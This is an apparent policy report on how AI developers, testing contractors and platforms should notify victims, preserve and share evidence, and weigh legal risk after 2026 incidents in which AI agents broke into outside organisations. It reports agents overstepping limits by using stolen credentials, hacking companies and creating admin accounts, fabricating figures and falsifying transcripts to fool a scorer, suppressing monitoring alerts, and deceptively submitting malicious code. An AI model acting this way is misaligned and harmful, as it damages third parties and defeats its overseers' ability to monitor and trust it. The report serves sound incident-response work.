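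Agents used exposed credentials in several of the 2026 incidents. Google's Gemini found passwords and other credentials in a public repository and used them to break into two companies. An OpenAI model that was answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found and used an exposed API key, which lets a program use an online service. The model then failed to find the figures and made them up. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) lists this case among six that OpenAI published in September.

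Scanning works well for tokens with a distinctive format, but it can easily miss an ordinary password. It also covers only the places the platform searches. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had repeatedly requested a page at Vanderbilt University and, in doing so, written a user's access key into a public log of the site's traffic. A scanner that searches code repositories would not have found the key there. A report that a token has leaked also does not show whether anyone has used it, so a developer whose agent used a leaked token still has to tell the issuer and the owner.

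### How the notices of 2026 compare

The Medicare case is unusual because parliament obtained the correspondence. Much less is known about how other developers notified the organisations their models had entered. Dates marked unknown in the table are missing from both the Associated Press timeline and OpenAI's August account.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
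| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI: website in an Irregular test | Unknown | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | By 4 August; sender unknown | 4 August, by OpenAI |
| Meta: one company in an Irregular test | Unknown | By 5 August | Unknown | 5 August, by Meta |
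| Google: three companies in Irregular tests | May | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September, by Google after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Anthropic: code maintainer in a UK AISI test | Summer, probably 25–28 July | Probably 28 July | Unknown | 23 October, by Anthropic |

The April date for Anthropic comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The dates for the maintainer's case are inferred. OpenAI wrote that 17 of the 19 events UK AISI found in late July involved models from another laboratory, which it did not name. The test Anthropic described in October closely resembles the evaluation in which UK AISI found those events.

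Anthropic published its three cases on its own initiative and said it had contacted the organisations, which it did not name. Meta disclosed its case six days later. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies only after The Wall Street Journal asked, about four months after the events. The publication date does not show when Google notified the three companies. It may have told them in May, or it may not have known about the hacks by then.

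Notification dates are the hardest to find, although they matter most to affected organisations. Developers could publish them without naming anyone. Until they do so routinely, outsiders can hardly tell whether OpenAI's 83 days were exceptional. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify the authorities there "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity. The Associated Press's account of Anthropic's July cases does not include the dates needed to check whether the company had moved that fast in those cases.

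### When a contractor runs the test

A single contractor can hold evidence about several developers' incidents. Irregular was running the tests in which OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models broke into real organisations, and its spokesperson linked Meta's case to a fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access, but Irregular's test environment was misconfigured and gave them access. One model exploited a weakness in a real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site.

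In its account of this case, OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified" without saying who notified them. The omission matters because a developer and a contractor can each assume that the other has notified those affected.

The contractor should usually send the first notice. It runs the environment, can see where the traffic went and will often know about the problem before the developer does. UK AISI detected the activity in its tests on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, so an outside service that depended on OpenAI for a warning would have waited at least six days.

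A contractor may also be the only party that can see how separate developers' agents are connected. In UK AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Neither developer could have traced the whole episode from its own model's transcripts. If each had written to GitHub separately, GitHub would have received two partial accounts of the same token.

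Leaving notification entirely to the contractor is risky because the contractor depends on developers for business and might be tempted to play down what a client's model did. A small website's owner may also ignore a message from a testing firm they have never heard of. So the notice should name the developer, and the developer should check that the contractor has sent it. If the contractor has not done so by an agreed deadline, perhaps 24 hours after detection, the developer should send its own.

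The two sides need to settle this before testing begins, along with who pays for any clean-up. On 4 August, OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing and establish "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". A contractor should also warn all its clients when it finds a fault in an environment they share, because other models may already have escaped the same way. OpenAI reported that Irregular had communicated about related incidents involving other laboratories, but did not say when.

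### OpenAI's wider review

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases of its agents misbehaving on outside websites. Meanwhile, independent researchers were finding such cases. On 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman expressing "serious alarm" about new evidence that agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate with each other (Blumenthal, 2026).

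OpenAI described the review in an update on 25 September. By then it had notified dozens of organisations and was notifying more on a rolling basis. It prioritised cases in which models might have bypassed an organisation's security controls or made an online service less available, and cases in which misaligned behaviour had harmed a website or service, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

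The review also covers what OpenAI calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites that someone may have to clean up. Governments, universities and public agencies run some of the websites involved. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes OpenAI's explanation that models working on research tasks often go to authoritative sources of public information.

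TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching around 50 petabytes of records with roughly 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence. OpenAI expects the work to take months and has described most of the cases so far as "low severity, with limited or no evidence of meaningful impact", according to Mint's *OpenAI is going month by month through rogue AI agent activity*.

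OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September and expected to notify more. Information Age gave the same figure when it reported on Kwon's testimony of 6 October. OpenAI also notifies organisations when it cannot establish whether the information its agents accessed was meant to be public, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. It is also not comparable with the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint.

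OpenAI also identified at least 53 incidents in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. According to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report that relays the BBC's, those users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI conceded that this was not an appropriate use of it. The company said it was working to remove the images from the outside sites. Users whose images are on those sites have at least as much reason to want a notice as the sites' owners.

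OpenAI generally withholds the names of organisations it notified when it thinks this is necessary to protect them. It says it wants to give them the facts and let them decide whether and when to go public. This protects organisations that still have a flaw to fix, but it also spares OpenAI some publicity, which is a good reason for OpenAI to publish counts and anonymised descriptions.

### Whether to notify every minor case

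The best argument for notifying everyone is that the developer often cannot judge how serious a case is. OpenAI made this point when it said that some organisations might conclude that the data was public all along, while others might find a security flaw they wanted to fix. A developer also has an interest in deciding that its own incidents are minor.

The Medicare case supports this argument. As far as OpenAI could tell, its agent had copied no patient records, so a scale based on personal data would have ranked the incident fairly low. In Australia, the incident still led to a government taskforce, a rapid review and a conversation between the prime minister and Altman.

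However, notices take time to prepare and to check. OpenAI's investigators have to verify each case, and time spent on a stray wiki edit leaves less for a possible break-in. Services Australia's staff needed several days to check a single message. If every developer wrote about every odd request its agents made, security teams would soon start treating these notices as junk mail and would more easily miss serious ones.

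A threshold for notification is also hard to define, as the German wiki shows. The Next Web notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category. Reuters judged the activity on the other sites closer to spam than to hacking. Yet a moderator had been deleting the wiki's pages by hand, in alphabetical order, while an agent made a backup with a name beginning "ZZZ". A short message from OpenAI could have saved the moderator a lot of work.

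A threshold based only on break-ins would also miss other kinds of harm. On 18 July, while working on example tasks for randomly chosen webpages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, but it could easily have wasted a detective's time or upset a victim's family.

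It therefore makes more sense to use severity to decide how and how fast to send a notice than whether to send one. If an agent has used someone's credentials, got past an access control, reached non-public data, changed something or deceived a person, the developer should make contact the same day, by telephone if possible. For agent spam, the developer can send one message listing all the pages that need cleaning up. Ordinary traffic that caused no disruption probably does not need a notice, although a developer could let website owners look up their own domain in a searchable record.

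OpenAI's order of priority is already close to this, but it lacks a public deadline for each level, so "rolling" notification can mean anything from a day to several months. A developer that sorts its own cases could also misclassify serious ones, by mistake or deliberately, so someone outside the company should check a sample of the cases it has classed as minor.

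## Preserving and exchanging evidence

In the invented notice, Calder AI asked Northgate Datasets to keep its logs. That request is urgent because many systems automatically delete logs after a few days or weeks. Once both companies have saved their records, they can combine them into one account of the incident.

### Saving the records

Each company should start by switching off automatic deletion for any data that might be evidence. A platform should keep access logs, account histories and copies of affected machines. A developer should keep transcripts, network logs and security alerts, along with the exact version of the model, the model's instructions and the test settings, since nobody can repeat the test without them. The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2002 guidelines recommend collecting the most short-lived evidence first, such as the contents of a computer's memory. Agents often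 work in temporary containers that disappear when a run ends, so a developer may have to copy those first.

Responders have to split the same few hours between containing an incident and preserving evidence. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI also copied the agents' main message board that day. Agents had gained control of the cluster running Artifactory by 19 July, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

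OpenAI also encrypted the research model behind most of the intrusion and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators from METR and Redwood could not run the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had to infer the model's reasons from old transcripts and could not test their explanations. A developer could avoid this problem by sealing one copy of the model and allowing supervised tests on another in an isolated network.

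Each company should work from copies and leave the originals untouched. For each file, it calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. It also keeps a chain of custody, which is a record of who collected the file, when and from which machine, and who has handled it since. This record is especially useful when one company's model has harmed the other, because either company may later suspect the other of changing the evidence. The companies can exchange hashes on the first day, before agreeing to exchange any files. If a file handed over weeks later still matches its hash, nobody has altered it since.

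### Building a joint timeline

The companies can begin by exchanging a short list of identifiers, such as account names, network addresses, hostnames and file hashes, and each can search its own records for them. They do not need to exchange all their logs, which would expose a lot of unrelated customer data. In July, a credential, a hostname and a storage account were enough to connect two investigations.

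Next, they need to align the times in their records by converting them all to UTC and checking how fast or slow each server's clock was running. A developer's transcripts may lack precise times. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. The investigators had to reconstruct those times, and they tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

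Developers and hosting platforms also have to agree on what counts as one event. A single download may be one tool call in a transcript and several hundred requests in a server log. *SoK Timeline based event reconstruction for digital forensics* (2025) points out that researchers have not settled on common terms either. Some say "artifacts" where others say "observable facets", and they use "event" inconsistently.

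Calder and Northgate's records from the first hour of the hypothetical incident might look like this. Northgate's log is in local time, one hour ahead of UTC.

| Entry | Time in the log | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Calder 1 | 02:08:40 | Run 318 reads a token beginning "ngd_7Q" in a public code repository |
| Calder 2 | 02:10:05 | Run 318 uses the token to log in to Northgate |
| Calder 3 | 02:31:20 | Run 318 requests the folder "survey-2025"; the transcript shows "download complete" |
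| Northgate 1 | 03:13:06 | Log-in to "mfield-archive" from 203.0.113.24 with a token beginning "ngd_7Q" |
| Northgate 2 | 03:34:22 | Same address requests "survey-2025"; server sends 40 of 212 megabytes before the connection closes |
| Northgate 3 | 03:52:10 | Someone at 198.51.100.7 uses the same token to list the account's files |

Northgate compares its server with a reference clock and finds it three minutes fast. Once Northgate subtracts an hour and three minutes from its log times, its log-in entry falls one second after Calder's, and its download request falls two seconds after Calder's. The token, folder and timing all match, so the companies can be confident that they have recorded the same events. They should measure the clock error separately, as Northgate did, because shifting one log until the entries line up could make unrelated events appear to match.

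| Time (UTC) | Event | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|
| 02:08:40 | Agent finds the token | Calder only |
| 02:10:05 | Agent logs in to "mfield-archive" | Both |
| 02:31:20 | Agent requests "survey-2025" | Both |
| 02:31:22 | Server sends 40 of 212 megabytes | Northgate only; Calder's transcript suggests a full download |
| 02:49:10 | Someone lists the files from a second address | Northgate only; identity unknown |

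Working alone, Calder would have told the account's owner that the agent had copied the whole folder. The agent may have misread an error, or the transcript may be wrong, but Northgate's server records are the better evidence of what the server sent. To investigate the last event, Calder should search its other runs for the second address, but it should not assume that the visitor was its agent, because anyone could have found the token in the public repository.

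### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face did something similar on a much larger scale. Its technical timeline, which skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. The company's responders started with the logs that agents had left in the Modal customer's sandbox. They matched these to individual commands, then compared them with Hugging Face's own logs from its API and dataset-processing machines.

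Grouping the agents' actions produced about 6,280 clusters, averaging fewer than three actions each, which was still far too many to work through by hand. Most of the actions achieved nothing, and the successful ones were scattered among them. Hugging Face therefore used AI to decode the agents' files, put the actions in order and list the exposed credentials.

The total includes preparation as well as what agents did inside Hugging Face. Daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July, before the first confirmed disclosure of production data. These preparatory actions make up more than a quarter of the total. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

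It is also a minimum, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs from the sandbox and could decipher most but not all of the encrypted material. Agents also reached Hugging Face through other services, and the company could see that activity only from its own end.

Hugging Face's timeline describes the intruder as a single agent that kept rebuilding its tools whenever a sandbox reset. OpenAI's transcripts showed that roughly 700 agents took part, sharing tools and stolen credentials through a message board. To the platform, one persistent intruder and hundreds of cooperating ones could look much the same. Wijk and colleagues did find support in the transcripts for Hugging Face's finding that the agents' access ended on 13 July.

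On other points, the public had to rely on one company's account. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* noted that Hugging Face's finding of no tampering with public models rested on the company's own investigation. The finding may still be correct, and Hugging Face was best placed to check. But Dubach points out that a search of the available logs cannot prove that nothing left the system.

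A joint timeline should also separate logged events from inferences. In the version that skybrian-links quotes, the agents accessed test solutions "stored in five datasets", but in the more careful version that Schneier quotes, this is only an inference from the datasets' names and files. A review by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit security organisation, found that the agents had extracted three partial datasets, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Both counts could be right, since an intruder can open a dataset without copying it, but readers need to know whether a count refers to datasets opened or copied.

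Outsiders may have evidence that neither company has thought to ask for. The agents had stored files in two public Hugging Face repositories that a threat-intelligence service happened to be monitoring. The service's automated system catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, as its analysts reported in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The uploads covered less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours, but they included the agents' tools and stolen files largely intact. The service therefore had an independent copy of the evidence that nobody at either company could have altered, though that copy included somebody else's stolen data.

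### When hosted models refuse the evidence

Hugging Face's logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and commercial models refused to analyse them. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face said that this let it finish in hours work that would usually take days, and that no attack data or credentials left its systems. It advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready to run locally before an incident.

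Cybersecurity filters initially hindered even Wijk and colleagues, who worked in OpenAI's offices and used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis. OpenAI then gave them access to the model without those filters. They called this access crucial for their work.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, would let Hugging Face use more advanced models to search its systems for other flaws. Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the intrusion with open-weight models when OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted the company to the programme, so the access was more useful for preventing future intrusions than for investigating this one. Anthropic also restricts access to its most capable cybersecurity models through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*.

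Developers could approve responders before an incident, so nobody has to apply for access during an attack. The intrusion happened mostly over a weekend, when an application might well have waited until Monday. Many companies also lack the computers to run a large model. The METR and Redwood investigation used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services in six days, though few victims would have as much material to analyse.

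However, thieves would want approved accounts, and agents in July were collecting this sort of credential. A responder using a hosted model also sends the evidence, perhaps including working passwords, to another company. If an OpenAI model had accepted Hugging Face's logs in mid-July, Hugging Face would have been sending them to OpenAI before either company knew that OpenAI's agents had broken in.

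Open-weight models avoid those problems, but attackers can use them too. Nvidia cited Hugging Face's experience when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July to promote open tools for defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers and may help attackers more. He wanted rigorous testing before release to determine whether a model raises the risk, Help Net Security reported.

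Pre-approved access still seems worth having, alongside a local model for the most sensitive material. The developer can limit access to named responders, record how they use it and let it expire unless renewed. Smaller organisations will rarely apply in advance, so they would need a quick way to get temporary approval, perhaps with a national cybersecurity agency or an established response firm vouching for them.

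### Checking the agents' own records

An agent's transcript can be wrong about what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those they evaluated. These passages were obvious tests, and the agents said they aimed to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. But the automated search for these passages missed several that the investigators already knew about, and subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

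Missing records were more common than false ones. Most transcripts lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, and some ended early. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. A platform could run a similar check by choosing 100 events from its own logs and asking the developer to find them in the transcripts.

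The way a developer selects transcripts also affects what investigators can find. OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Such a search is likely to miss activity that nobody yet knows to look for. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board, whatever they had done there.

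The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An AI summary also did not make clear that an agent in the transcripts was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description.

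They also had reason to be cautious because the model they used for the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running about 5% of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model, GLM-5.2, although that model can also make mistakes. Hugging Face's reconstruction relied partly on logs that the agents had left behind, which made the comparison with its own server logs especially important.

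Developers and platforms can't check every line of records this long. They should concentrate on the entries needed to establish who was harmed, such as those showing whether an agent copied or changed a file. A person should read those entries in the original record and compare them with a log that the agent could not edit.

### Labels and formats for sharing

Security teams already have a simple way to say who may see shared information. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Version 2.0, from 2022, has five:

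| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

TLP:AMBER+STRICT would have suited a confidential list of suspicious accounts and hostnames from Hugging Face to its large customers on 16 July. Recipients follow TLP labels because they want to keep receiving information, but the labels aren't contracts. They also don't cover some questions that matter for AI incidents, such as whether a recipient may paste a document into a hosted model or train a model on a transcript. The sender should answer these in a sentence next to the label.

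STIX and TAXII are standards for exchanging information between computers. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for describing indicators of compromise, software flaws, attack methods and the connections between them. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a way to send and collect those descriptions over the web. Northgate could publish the address 203.0.113.24 as a STIX indicator on a TAXII server, and other platforms' security software could collect it and search their own logs for the address within minutes.

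STIX handles addresses, file hashes and times well. It also lets the sender record how confident they are and attach different sharing labels to different parts of a message. But its creators designed it around human attackers. It defines a "threat actor" as a person, group or organisation believed to have malicious intent, which is a poor fit for an agent that was trying to pass a test.

A developer could attach a transcript to a STIX message as a file and list the model as a piece of software with a version number. The receiving program would have no standard way to tell the agent's reasoning from its actions, however, or to learn which safeguards the developer had switched off. The developer would need to send a short supplement with:

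- the model's exact version and the run identifier
- the task and instructions given to the agent
- the tools and internet access it was supposed to have
- the safeguards that were on or off
- any known gaps or false passages in the transcript

STIX lets companies add their own fields, so they could put this information in the message itself. That would help only if several developers and platforms agreed on the same fields, because other companies' software would ignore fields it did not recognise.

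### Personal data and live credentials

Incident logs often contain the secrets the intruder was after, such as credentials. Before anyone shares the logs, the company that issued a credential should revoke it, and the sender should shorten the copy in the logs to its first few characters in case the revocation failed.

Two companies with long lists of credentials to compare can use a keyed hash. Each company runs its credentials through the same formula with a shared secret key, and then they compare the results. A match shows that both hold the same credential, without either of them sending it. An ordinary hash, which has no key, is less safe for passwords because someone could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

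Personal data should be handled differently from other evidence. Hugging Face said the only customer records the agents read were operational data linked to searches of its datasets. Search records can still reveal what a person is working on, and OpenAI would not have needed names to trace its agents. A platform can replace each name with a consistent label, such as "user 17", so that investigators can still follow one account through the logs. It should store the list matching labels to names separately and share a name only when investigators need it.

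Automated tools can find most credentials and email addresses in plain text, but they easily miss secrets inside screenshots or encrypted files. In July, agents moved some data in both forms. Someone should check a sample before the company sends anything. The company should replace each removed item with a note, such as "Northgate access token, revoked 3 March", because a reader who sees only a blank cannot tell whether the missing text mattered.

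The public and the other company will usually need different versions of the evidence. Hugging Face's animated replay of the intrusion shows the agents' techniques as the company observed them, but removes or generalises live credentials, hostnames and indicators. That suits a public audience, but removing the same details from Hugging Face's 20 July reply to OpenAI would have cut the hostname that best tied the intrusion to OpenAI.

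## Legal risk and trade secrets as obstacles to sharing

Even after a company has removed passwords and personal data from its evidence, its lawyers may not want to share the evidence. They may worry that the recipient will use it in a lawsuit, or that competitors will learn how the company trains its models. Some of these worries have a much stronger legal basis than others. US law matters most because most of the legal action over the July intrusion has been in the United States.

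### Civil claims

Hugging Face probably has the strongest claim against OpenAI, but in July its CEO, Delangue, asked for complete traces of the agents' activity and for computing power instead of suing (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*).

If Hugging Face did sue, it could bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. A victim can sue under the Act after losing at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring systems. Hugging Face's clean-up almost certainly cost more than that. However, the Act covers only intentional access and rules out claims over negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence claim wouldn't require intent, but courts are often reluctant to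 award damages for purely financial losses in such cases.

Developers also fear, with reason, that plaintiffs will use their disclosures against them, since a company's own statements are generally admissible as evidence against it. Bonta's complaint of 16 November cites OpenAI's October disclosure that its internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His figure of more than 80 incidents also came from OpenAI.

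Other developers face the same problem. Four days before Bonta sued, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), draws on press reports of incidents such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's attorney general has cited the Hugging Face intrusion in asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than compensating Hugging Face would.

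Still, silence would not have protected OpenAI for long, because Hugging Face had published its own account and a court can order both companies to hand over logs and transcripts once somebody sues. Bonta also criticises OpenAI for a "lack of transparency", so withholding information carries a legal risk too.

Some existing rules make it safer for companies to cooperate. In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair made after an incident to prove negligence, so a developer can fix its test environment without the fix counting as an admission. Plaintiffs also usually cannot use the companies' statements in settlement talks to prove liability. A platform has two years to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the companies can sign a tolling agreement to pause this deadline so that the platform does not have to sue its partner during a joint investigation.

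### Intent when nobody ordered the intrusion

Liability under computer-misuse laws usually depends on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A company can be responsible for what its employees intend at work, but an AI agent is not an employee, and the law is unsettled on whether a company can acquire criminal intent through one. Delangue's statement that he saw no malicious intent does not settle the matter either, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access but not always malice.

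Prosecutors could argue that somebody at the developer was wilfully blind. The US Supreme Court explained in 2011 that this means believing something is very likely true and deliberately avoiding finding out, which requires more than carelessness. OpenAI's responders decided on 27 June to let the test continue, but that looks more like bad judgement than an effort to avoid finding out. A developer that ran the same test in the same way today would have a much weaker excuse.

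A lawsuit filed on 29 September may test this. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST points to OpenAI's decision to disable the agents' cyber safeguards and give them tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and said in its August report that the models' actions were unintended.

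LASST also relies on a California law, in force since 1 January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Ruling out that defense doesn't obviously prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which California's computer-crime law requires. A court would have to decide whether removing the safeguards is enough to prove it.

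Hugging Face is not a party to the lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. California's computer-crime law lets the owner of an affected computer sue, but LASST, the safety group that brought the case, owned none of the affected computers. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, claiming that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the hack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is asking for an injunction, not compensation.

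California Attorney General Bonta has mostly avoided the question of intent. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He argues that this was unfair competition and a public nuisance, and neither theory depends entirely on showing that somebody wanted the agents to break in.

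The complaint seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline would bring the total to about $44 million per defendant. Counting affected organisations instead would produce a total that is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. A court may well refuse to count every action, since many of them failed or were preparatory, but a developer's lawyers will have noticed that a plaintiff can use a detailed timeline to count violations.

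### The FTC and Senate inquiries

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was investigating the two companies. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

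The demands are the latest major step in the probe to become public. They let the FTC gather evidence before a possible lawsuit and do not mean that it has found a violation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has nonetheless suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

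The request for marketing material matters because the FTC can sue over deceptive claims, and it can compare what a company promised about safety with what its incident records show. Curi's source also said the agency planned to make executives testify and would later send demands to third-party AI organisations. A platform or evaluator that has received a developer's transcripts might therefore have to hand them over too.

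The FTC can demand transcripts directly from the developer, so the risk that it will demand them from the hosting platform is a weaker reason to withhold evidence than it first appears. US law also generally exempts documents produced under these demands from public-records requests, although the FTC can use them in court. The companies can reduce the remaining risk by agreeing to warn each other, where the law allows, before handing over shared material, so that the owner has time to ask for confidential treatment.

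Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September. He asked for documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. When reporters asked about the inquiry, OpenAI pointed to the detailed report it had already published, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*. Neither side appears to have published answers since the deadline.

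Hawley's letter shows why developers worry about opening their records. He used the METR and Redwood review as evidence that OpenAI had known of rogue behaviour and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that the review did not establish when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. But Hawley also objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", so publishing less would not have prevented his criticism.

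A senator's letter is only a request, but a committee can issue a subpoena. Congressional committees also maintain that they do not have to respect attorney–client privilege, so a company may have to give the Senate an analysis that it could withhold from a plaintiff.

### What legal privilege protects

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", meaning documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. OpenAI's transcripts and Hugging Face's server logs existed before any lawyer became involved, so they are not privileged, although an investigator's analysis of them might be.

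For this reason, a company that has suffered a breach often has its law firm hire the security investigators. US courts have rejected this arrangement in three well-known cases:

- **Capital One (2020).** The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant before its breach. Its lawyers then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same services. The bank gave the resulting report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. The court ordered the bank to give it to the customers suing it, because Mandiant would have written much the same report without a lawsuit.
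- **Clark Hill (2021).** This law firm said it had run one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another for its lawyers. The judge found that only the second had produced a report explaining the breach. The firm had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI, and it contained advice on improving security, so the judge ordered the firm to produce it.
- **Rutter's (2021).** Lawyers for this chain of convenience stores hired the security firm Kroll to find out whether intruders had taken payment-card data. A company witness said he had not been expecting lawsuits at the time. The court decided that Kroll had been finding facts, not preparing for litigation.

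Target did better in 2015 by running two separate investigations, one for the payment-card companies and one for its lawyers. A small platform could hardly afford to do this.

The rulings give companies a reason to make their reports less useful, because a report is easier to protect if few people read it and it contains no security advice. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their contact with the client's staff and limited who could see their conclusions. Some lawyers preferred to have no written report. The interviews cannot show exactly how common these practices are, but they are firsthand accounts from people who do this work.

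Privilege is even harder to keep in a joint investigation. A company usually loses attorney–client privilege over a document by showing it to an outsider. It can share work product with some outsiders without losing protection, but not with a likely opponent in court, such as a platform that its AI agent has broken into. Companies with the same legal interest can sign a common-interest agreement to keep the protection, but a developer and the platform it harmed may struggle to convince a judge that their interests match.

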